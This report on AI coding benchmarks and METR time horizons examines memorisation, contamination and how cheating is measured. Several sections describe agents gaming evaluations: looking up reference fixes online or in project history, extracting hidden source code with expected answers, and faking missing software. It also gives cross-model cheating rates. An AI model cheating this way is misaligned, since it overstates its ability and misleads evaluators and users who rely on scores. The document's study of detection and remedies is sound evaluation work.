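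A model that can recall a patch might have solved the task anyway, so tasks that are hard to pass without memory provide better evidence that it raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a Django setting, `edit_only`, that isn't explicitly requested in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. That information may have come from Django's release notes rather than the patch, but a developer working on the issue at the time couldn't have known it.

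If GPT-5.2 passed all 31 tasks because of what it had seen in training, those passes added 6.2 points to its score. The true effect could be smaller, since some passes may have been lucky guesses, or larger, since memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks.

### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Liang and colleagues also gave ten models an issue and the project's name, and asked which file needed fixing. The models couldn't see the code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 did best:

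| Source of the issues | o3's accuracy, all issues | o3's accuracy, issues with no file path or import line |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of the original SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

Scores in the last column are 20 points lower on newer issues than on SWE-bench Verified. Memory may explain some of this gap, but OpenAI's annotators also selected the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which make the file easier to guess. The rest of the original benchmark is a fairer comparison because its tasks were not selected this way. Scores on the newer issues are 13 points lower than on those tasks, with a 95% range of about 11 points either way. All ten models did worse on the newer issues, which supports the memory explanation, although the newer issues may also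 have been harder.

Liang and colleagues also conclude that models are biased towards the twelve SWE-bench projects. The table gives little support for this, since o3 did almost as well on other popular projects as on new issues from those twelve.

Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar test with two older Claude models but required them to name every file that the reference patch changed. Given the issue and a list of file names, the models succeeded on 73% to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps collecting new GitHub issues, they succeeded on 43% to 44% of tasks from January 2025 and 22% to 28% of those from September 2025. The models' training data ends before both months, so memory can't explain the drop between them. A change in the mix of tasks can evidently move the result by 15 points or more.

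The gap also depends on the scoring rule. It disappeared when one correct file was enough, with Claude 3.5 scoring 87% on the January tasks and 84% on SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers took away the list of file names, the gap returned, with scores of 35% on the January tasks and 73% on SWE-bench Verified. The model evidently knew the layout of the SWE-bench projects or remembered the tasks themselves, but this experiment can't show which.

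### Disguised projects and private code

Old and new tasks can differ in difficulty, which makes scores on them hard to compare. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by disguising the old tasks instead of using new ones. Their software renamed a project's files, functions and classes (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), then translated the agent's edits back before grading. They also reworded the issue, reordered code within files and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did.

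Applying every disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Renaming had the largest effect, and rewording the issue had almost none. Agents also explored for much longer. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 before submitting the same patch.

Misleading names could make code harder for anyone to read, including people. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27% (19 tasks) both with and without the disguise. This supports the familiarity explanation, but the test was small. If the model's passes had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have lost only four or five of the 19, and a drop that small could be missed by chance.

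The three models kept between 76% and 92% of their original scores, so most of their success didn't depend on familiar names. Some of the remaining success could still come from memorisation, because a model may recognise a known bug under new names.

Models are unlikely to have trained on private code, and agents can't find the fix online, so private code offers another comparison. The best SWE-Bench Pro score on private code from startups was 10 points below the best on Scale Labs' public leaderboard. But the private tasks may be harder, and the two scores may come from different models, so the gap doesn't measure contamination.

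### Finding the answer during the test

Retrieval leaves a record in the agent's log, so it is easier to detect than memory. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, had an AI auditor read 731 logs of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro at its highest effort setting. The auditor didn't know which attempts had passed. Jain of Cursor reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the agent retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the project's stored history.

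Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

Opus 4.8 didn't need most of the fixes it retrieved. If every task where it looked up the answer had counted as a failure, its score would have dropped to about 32%. Scale AI found much the same when it prepared the second version of SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of those tasks without access to GitHub. In both cases, retrieval inflated the score by far less than the number of copied answers suggests.

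Some models retrieve answers far more often than others. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined only passing attempts, and counted a violation when there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. On matched sets of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the share of passing attempts with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers didn't give every model the same internet access or project history, so the test set-up may explain part of the change.

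The 73% can't be used to correct Fable 5's 80.3% score, because Luo and colleagues studied Scale AI's own runs, which may have had different settings from the ones behind that score. But it does make retrieval a likely explanation for how Fable 5 passed some of the broken tasks.

### How often do current agents cheat?

NIST traces reward hacking to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding results. If a shortcut can pass a training task, the model may learn to take shortcuts. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in its scoring code, even though they could say when asked that users wouldn't want this. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model the company was training jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, while its other benchmark scores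 did not, and that Poolside suspected a reward hack and found one.

AI judges can detect many cases of cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, and found that a language model reading the results was highly effective at spotting clear cases. Extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, warns that its automated monitor can miss cases, so it treats the cheating rates it measures on cybersecurity tests as lower bounds.

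The most recent comparison is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. It includes a benchmark of 25 scenarios that records how often agents cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
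| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates depend on the scenarios and the instructions given to the model. In CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11%, nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's tracker. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that this was still the lowest rate in the test, and that the next lowest was 39%. A CheatBench researcher told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can reduce cheating, while Jain saw more attempts to cheat when the prompt told agents to keep working without stopping.

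A cheating rate can't be subtracted from a benchmark score. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs, yet it solved 94.9% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in an environment that blocked retrieval. Even a low cheating rate can matter in everyday use. If an agent had 50 opportunities to cheat each working day and took 0.8% of them, it would cheat about twice a week.

### What to do with a run that cheated

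Once evaluators find a pass that came from cheating, they have to decide how to count it. Jain's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro show how much depends on the decision:

| Treatment of passes that used a retrieved fix | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 87.1% |
| Count them as failures | about 32% |
| Leave those tasks out | about 71% |
| Block retrieval and run the whole benchmark again | 73.0% |

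Counting the tasks on which a model cheated as failures penalises the cheating but understates the model's coding ability, since it could have solved most of them honestly. Running the benchmark again gives the best estimate of what the model can do without cheating, but requires another full set of runs. Leaving the tasks out gives a figure close to the repeat run, but only by luck, because the remaining tasks could have been much easier or harder than the ones removed. METR faces a similar choice with time horizons, because it reviews suspicious runs before calculating the horizons.

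### Remedies and their costs

The most straightforward fix is to stop models from looking up answers. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues removed the later project history, cut off all internet access except the connection to the model, and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the project. Grading in a fresh copy exposed agents that had faked a missing piece of software outside their patch. This set-up is less realistic, since programmers look things up all the time, and it doesn't stop models from remembering answers.

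With these protections and repaired tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, so the benchmark is now saturated for the best models. Leading models can therefore score very highly without looking up the fix, but the fixes are older than the models and some may have been in their training data.

Evaluators can keep a model from relying on remembered answers by testing it only on tasks from after its training cutoff. SWE-rebench collects new GitHub issues for this purpose, and LiveCodeBench collects new programming contest problems. The resulting samples are small. SWE-rebench's September 2025 set had 50 tasks, so a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 points either way. Models tested in different months also face different tasks, and each set is fresh only until developers train a model on newer data.

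Private test sets, such as the tasks that Scale AI holds back from SWE-Bench Pro, can stay the same for longer. But outsiders can't check private tasks for faults, and Dan and colleagues had to repair or remove 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so secrecy also depends on what the developer does with them. A private benchmark's owner may also have a stake in the results. Cursor, for example, prefers its own private benchmark and sells a model that competes with others it tests.

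Newly written tasks have no earlier solution to remember or find. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), engineers designed, built and checked every task themselves. This takes a lot of expert time. Just reviewing the flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which already had problems and solutions, took 23 engineers 404 hours. Invented tasks may also differ from the work that real projects need. Once published, they can still end up in training data, so OpenAI recommends password protection and marker strings that let developers filter benchmark files out.

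## How is a time horizon calculated, and what do its hours mean?

METR keeps about 85% of its time-horizon tasks private, so models are less likely to have seen the answers than on a benchmark built from public code. But a time horizon also depends on how accurately METR measures the time people take. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, its top-scoring model at the time, at 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% time horizon at about 70 minutes. Both figures come from the same curve, and their meaning depends on how steep it is and on which people METR timed.

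### Timing people

The tasks behind the Opus 4.6 figures come from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Time people take | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Work out from example files how to convert data between two formats, and write a Python script that does it (56 minutes) |
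| RE-Bench | 5 | 8 hours | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled |

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

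For HCAST, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They average about five years of relevant experience and work in the same environment as the agents. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues started with about 460 attempts and kept the 286 that succeeded and followed the rules.

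The other two collections, SWAA and RE-Bench, are handled differently. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds, so METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could. Every RE-Bench task therefore counts as eight hours long, and an agent has to match the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on it.

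When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of all n times. Suppose three programmers fix the date bug in Almanac, the invented library, in 20, 40 and 80 minutes. The geometric mean is 40 minutes, while the ordinary average is about 47. The geometric mean suits these data because human times vary by multiples, with someone about as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts the models' success better than the ordinary average does. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would increase the measured task lengths by about 25%.

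Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. If one programmer fixes the Almanac bug in 40 minutes and another gives up after three hours, METR records 40 minutes. Kwa and colleagues left failures out because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, an interruption or the wrong specialism. But this makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, especially the long ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

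Some tasks have no successful attempt. Researchers estimated the length of 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks in the original study, and most of the longer tasks have only an estimate.

### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks. Its staff use these tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a tool that doesn't respond properly. The development tasks are separate from the test tasks because adjusting the scaffold to the test tasks would inflate the result.

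The agent then makes six independent attempts at each test task, each with a limited time and text budget. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts that may involve reward hacking, and staff look for others by hand. Several people review the flagged attempts and decide whether to change their scores. METR also checks whether the agent had enough text budget to finish. It says the process takes at least one to two weeks.

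### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

P(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here P(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so going from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as going from four to eight. The fit uses the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, b, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

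Many tasks belong to families of variations on the same idea, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, so b × log2(h/t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Solving for t gives:

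80% time horizon = h / 2^(1.386/b)

For Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon is about 10.3 times the 80% one, or 3.36 doublings. Dividing 1.386, the log-odds of 80% success, by 3.36 gives a slope of about 0.41 per doubling. (METR's 2026 note uses natural logarithms, which make the same slope 0.59.) *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) gives an average of roughly 0.6 per doubling for the models in the original study. At that slope, the 50% time horizon is about five times the 80% one, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, compared with 1.5 for Opus 4.6. The curve for Opus 4.6 is therefore unusually shallow, and it predicts a fair chance of success on very long tasks but also a noticeable failure rate on short ones.

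Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% time horizon isn't a separate measurement. METR points out that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% time horizon, because the new successes flatten the curve.

### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The logistic curve doesn't explain why longer tasks are harder. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple reason. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, and one failed step ruins the whole attempt. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate decays like a radioactive material, and the 50% time horizon is its half-life:

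P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

In this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice to finish a two-day project.

The model also implies that the 80% time horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% one, a ratio of about 1 to 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, about 1 to 4, close enough given the noise.

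Opus 4.6 matches a constant failure rate much less closely. A constant rate would give it an 80% time horizon of almost four hours, not 70 minutes. But some of that difference comes from how METR fits the curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial, and a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. They therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% time horizon and lowers the 80% one.

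To measure the effect, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours, so the ratio between them dropped to a little over 4 to 1. METR also tried giving all models the same slope, which produced a ratio of about 5 to 1 and predicted results on left-out tasks better than any other method it tested. The 10 to 1 ratio is therefore probably exaggerated, but both of these ratios are still above the 3 to 1 that Ord's model predicts.

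Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard way to describe failure rates that change over time:

P(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the further it has got. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, which corresponds to a ratio of 6.6 to 1 between the two time horizons. The three curves give quite different predictions for an agent with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours:

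| Time people take | METR's logistic curve for Opus 4.6 | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% | 35% |

The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead. But the Weibull's 99% time horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord concludes that 99% time horizons are very uncertain. METR doesn't report them, and says it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths to measure them.

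A k below 1 can arise even if agents don't become more dependable as they work. Ord noted in his first paper that a mixture of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate. A mixture of easier and harder tasks of the same length could too, and METR's tasks are such a mixture.

### What 50% means for a single task

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

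So a 50% time horizon doesn't mean that each task of that length is a coin toss, and running the agent again helps less than it would if each were. If the agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest, at least one of four attempts succeeds on about 65% of tasks, compared with 94% if every task were a coin toss. A developer who has learned which kinds of task an agent can handle could choose work that it nearly always completes, including some that would take a person much longer than two hours. The time horizon alone doesn't help with that choice, because it doesn't distinguish between tasks of the same length.

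The hours also refer to a single connected task. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or copies of a model could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

An agent with a 12-hour time horizon also doesn't necessarily beat professionals at every shorter task. Kwa and colleagues applied a similar calculation to the people they had timed and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR would pay for up to eight hours on a task. They consider this figure artificially low because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to ability. But it does show that an eight-hour time horizon isn't the same as the performance of a typical person given eight hours.

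### Hours for a newcomer

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take a person who is new to the work, not how long the agent runs. METR designs its tasks to need little background so that people and agents start on equal terms, whereas a project's own staff know its code, past bugs and priorities.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on real issues from one of METR's internal repositories. Maintainers fixed the issues during their normal work, and contractors then attempted the same ones. One issue, which involved an error message about a missing file, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another, which involved the statistics behind METR's error bars, took a maintainer 20 minutes. A contractor spent 113 minutes on it, and the fix still needed changes before it could be merged. Overall, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

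The agents' results matched the time-horizon curves' predictions based on the contractors' times, but were worse than the predictions based on the maintainers' times. If the ratios between contractors' and maintainers' times were the same for harder issues, an agent with a 12-hour time horizon would have a 50% chance of success on issues that take a maintainer between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours. This conversion is rough because the experiment covered only a handful of issues in one repository and three models from 2024.

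### Are the human times good enough?

The writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the data on human times are so poor that the results can't support any meaningful conclusion. METR did not comment before the article came out, but its researchers have addressed most of the same points elsewhere.

Witkin first objects to the sample. METR found the 140 people who did the HCAST tasks mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin estimates that each task in the original study had about three successful timings, often from people who had also been timed on other tasks. He considers the sample far too small to represent software engineers, let alone humans in general.

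METR agrees that it collected few timings, and says that because tasks and timings are very expensive, it did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result. Its main aim was to measure growth across tasks whose lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000. An error of two or three times matters much less on that scale than it does for the time horizon of a single model. In its later note, METR compared people who had done the same task and estimated that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

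This only partly answers Witkin. Comparing METR's contractors with each other shows how much they vary, but not whether engineers from METR's network are generally faster or slower than others.

Witkin also objects to how the contractors were paid. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so a slower worker earned more for the same task. They also received a bonus for succeeding and a larger one for being the fastest, but Witkin argues that most people had little chance of being the fastest and were better off taking their time.

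The pay scheme probably affected the times, but it isn't obvious that it lengthened them. Suppose a contractor earns $80 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average. Under the rules Witkin describes, success adds $160 and the fastest time adds another $320. Working slowly for an extra hour earns $80, but it loses money on average if it cuts the chance of being fastest by more than 25 percentage points. The contractor could also have spent that hour on another task with its own bonuses. Kwa and colleagues describe an incentive in the opposite direction, in which contractors could earn more by making a quick guess or giving up early and moving on.

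Witkin's strongest evidence is about expertise. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know. Witkin concludes from this, and from the gap between contractors and maintainers, that METR's times are inflated and that its time horizons therefore are too.

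METR accepts that its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take in their usual job. It does not adjust the hours, but tells readers to think of them as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. Witkin replies that employers mostly give people work they already know how to do, so experienced staff are the right comparison. The better comparison depends on the decision. A company choosing between an agent and an outside contractor can use METR's hours roughly as they are, but a maintainer deciding whether to hand a familiar bug to an agent would need much shorter estimates.

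Witkin adds that the inflation may be greatest on long tasks, where expertise saves the most time, and that this would distort the growth rate as well as the level. But METR also drops failed attempts, which makes long tasks look too short. The published timings don't show which error is larger.

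## How fast are time horizons growing, and how certain is the trend?

METR has published three main estimates of the doubling time, which is how long it takes the leading models' 50% time horizon to double. Each estimate is shorter than the one before:

| Published | Based on | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original tasks, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
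| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, models since 2023 | about 4.3 months | 7 times |
| November 2026 | TH2, a set with longer tasks | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

If time horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year, so small differences in d compound quickly. Over two years, they grow about 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time and about 100-fold with a 3.6-month one.

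The growth rate is better established than the time horizon of any single model, because many errors affect old and new models alike. It is harder to say whether growth is still speeding up, since that depends on the newest models, whose time horizons are the least certain.

### Do errors in the human times distort the growth rate?

If METR's contractors took twice as long as they should have on every task, every time horizon would be double its correct value, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact, allowing for tasks with few timings, failed attempts, and lengths that researchers had only estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between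 two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, and accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

Witkin suspects an error that grows with task length, which would change the doubling time. Suppose METR's human times are right for one-minute tasks but five times too long for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. Going from one minute to 16 hours on METR's scale takes 9.9 doublings, but only 7.6 after correcting the times, so a 4.3-month doubling time would really be 5.6 months.

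The error could also make growth look too slow. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest programmers, those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

### What changed in January 2026

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring was faulty or the tasks were easy to reward-hack. METR also switched the software it uses to run the tests, which made little difference overall.

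The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

METR used to estimate that Opus 4.5's time horizon was 54 times GPT-4's, but its estimate rose to 91 times with Time Horizon 1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so Time Horizon 1.1 measures a slightly different trend.

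About half of the drop in METR's doubling time, from about seven months to 4.3, comes from counting only models since 2023, and the rest comes from switching to new tasks. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019 and 165 days for models since 2023. The new tasks shortened the second figure to 131 days. The early models were missing from the new tests, so METR filled in their old values to estimate the doubling time for the full period, which stayed at 196 days.

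The 131-day doubling time has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, or growth of about 5 to 11 times a year. November's estimate of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is inside that interval. It is therefore compatible with no change in the growth rate since January, especially as METR changed the tasks again.

Estimates from shorter periods vary even more. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024. By January 2026, METR's figure for all models since 2024 was 109 days on the original tasks and 89 days on the new ones. Doubling every 89 days would mean growth of 17 times a year, but the estimate is based on so few models that a couple of releases can move it.

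### Why the newest models are the hardest to measure

In April 2026, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, summarised METR's time horizons for leading models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
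| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. To set an upper limit, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and METR had few such tasks left. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

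An invented example shows how much a few long tasks can matter. Suppose a set has 20 tasks that take people 15 minutes, 20 that take an hour, ten that take four hours and ten that take 16 hours. An agent gets one attempt at each and solves 19, 17 and 7 of the three shorter groups. Fitting METR's logistic curve, without its task weights, gives these results for different numbers of 16-hour tasks solved:

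| 16-hour tasks solved | Total solved | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 45 of 60 | 5.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 4 of 10 | 47 of 60 | 10.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 49 of 60 | 24.9 hours | 2.2 hours |

Solving two more long tasks raises the pass rate from 78% to 82% and multiplies the 50% time horizon by about 2.5. The new value is longer than any task in the set, so it depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the data. Solving two fewer tasks only divides the time horizon by 1.7. METR's intervals are lopsided in the same way. Opus 4.6's upper limit is 5.5 times the central estimate, and its lower limit is less than half the central estimate.

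METR's real data are about as sensitive. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change Opus 4.6's time horizon, which he remembered as 14 and a half hours, to something like eight or 20 hours.

Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty interval, but only until models can solve those tasks too. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and its interval was wide again. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, so task lengths are least reliable in the range used to measure the newest models.

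In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview was right at that limit. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the limit applied only to measurements at 50% success, and that the same tasks were still hard enough to measure 80% or 95% reliability.

Marcus is right that the ceiling matters less at 80%, as the invented example also suggests, but progress looks no slower at 80%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of about four hours, more than three times Opus 4.6's 70 minutes. Some of that increase may be noise, because both values depend on the slope of a fitted curve.

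### A correction and a disputed result

Changes in METR's calculations can also change the published values. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, and its 80% time horizon rose from about 63 minutes to 70. An overly strong penalty would explain both changes, because it makes the curve too flat. The correction to the 50% value equals about a month of growth at the January rate, far less than the uncertainty from having so few hard tasks.

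Reward hacking caused a much bigger problem in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The agent had extracted hidden source code containing expected answers, among other exploits. As Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports, METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11 hours |
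| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 16 months of growth at the November rate. A trend line that includes GPT-5.6 Sol therefore depends heavily on how METR treats the model's cheating.

Some estimates for later models don't use METR's tasks. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate assumes that the index and the time horizon keep rising together beyond the range METR could check.

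### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues addressed the ceiling with TH2, whose longer tasks gave the 3.6-month doubling time. However, the human times for the new tasks are only estimates. Errors in these estimates would often cancel out across many tasks, but they would bias the growth rate if researchers tended to overestimate times for the longest tasks more than for shorter ones.

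The update also covers work that software can't grade. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose these tasks because AI research requires similar judgement, for instance in deciding which experiment is worth running.

A likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. Rewarding a model for picking a good research direction is much harder if nobody will know for a year whether it was good. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the results and welcomed the more creative tests.

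Two tasks are too few to show how far models trail people on judgement in general, or whether the gap is closing. Counting useful designs can also miss progress, because if one model's designs are hopeless and the next model's are almost good enough, both score zero. METR would need finer scores from several generations of models to compare progress on judgement with the 3.6-month doubling time.

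### Is growth exponential, faster or levelling off?

Exponential growth means that the doubling time stays the same. In its original study, METR fitted an exponential curve, a straight line and a hyperbola to the time horizons of models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two.

This doesn't rule out faster-than-exponential growth. A hyperbola is an extreme version, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last and the time horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. Growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last would also reach infinity eventually, but over a few years it would look much like an exponential.

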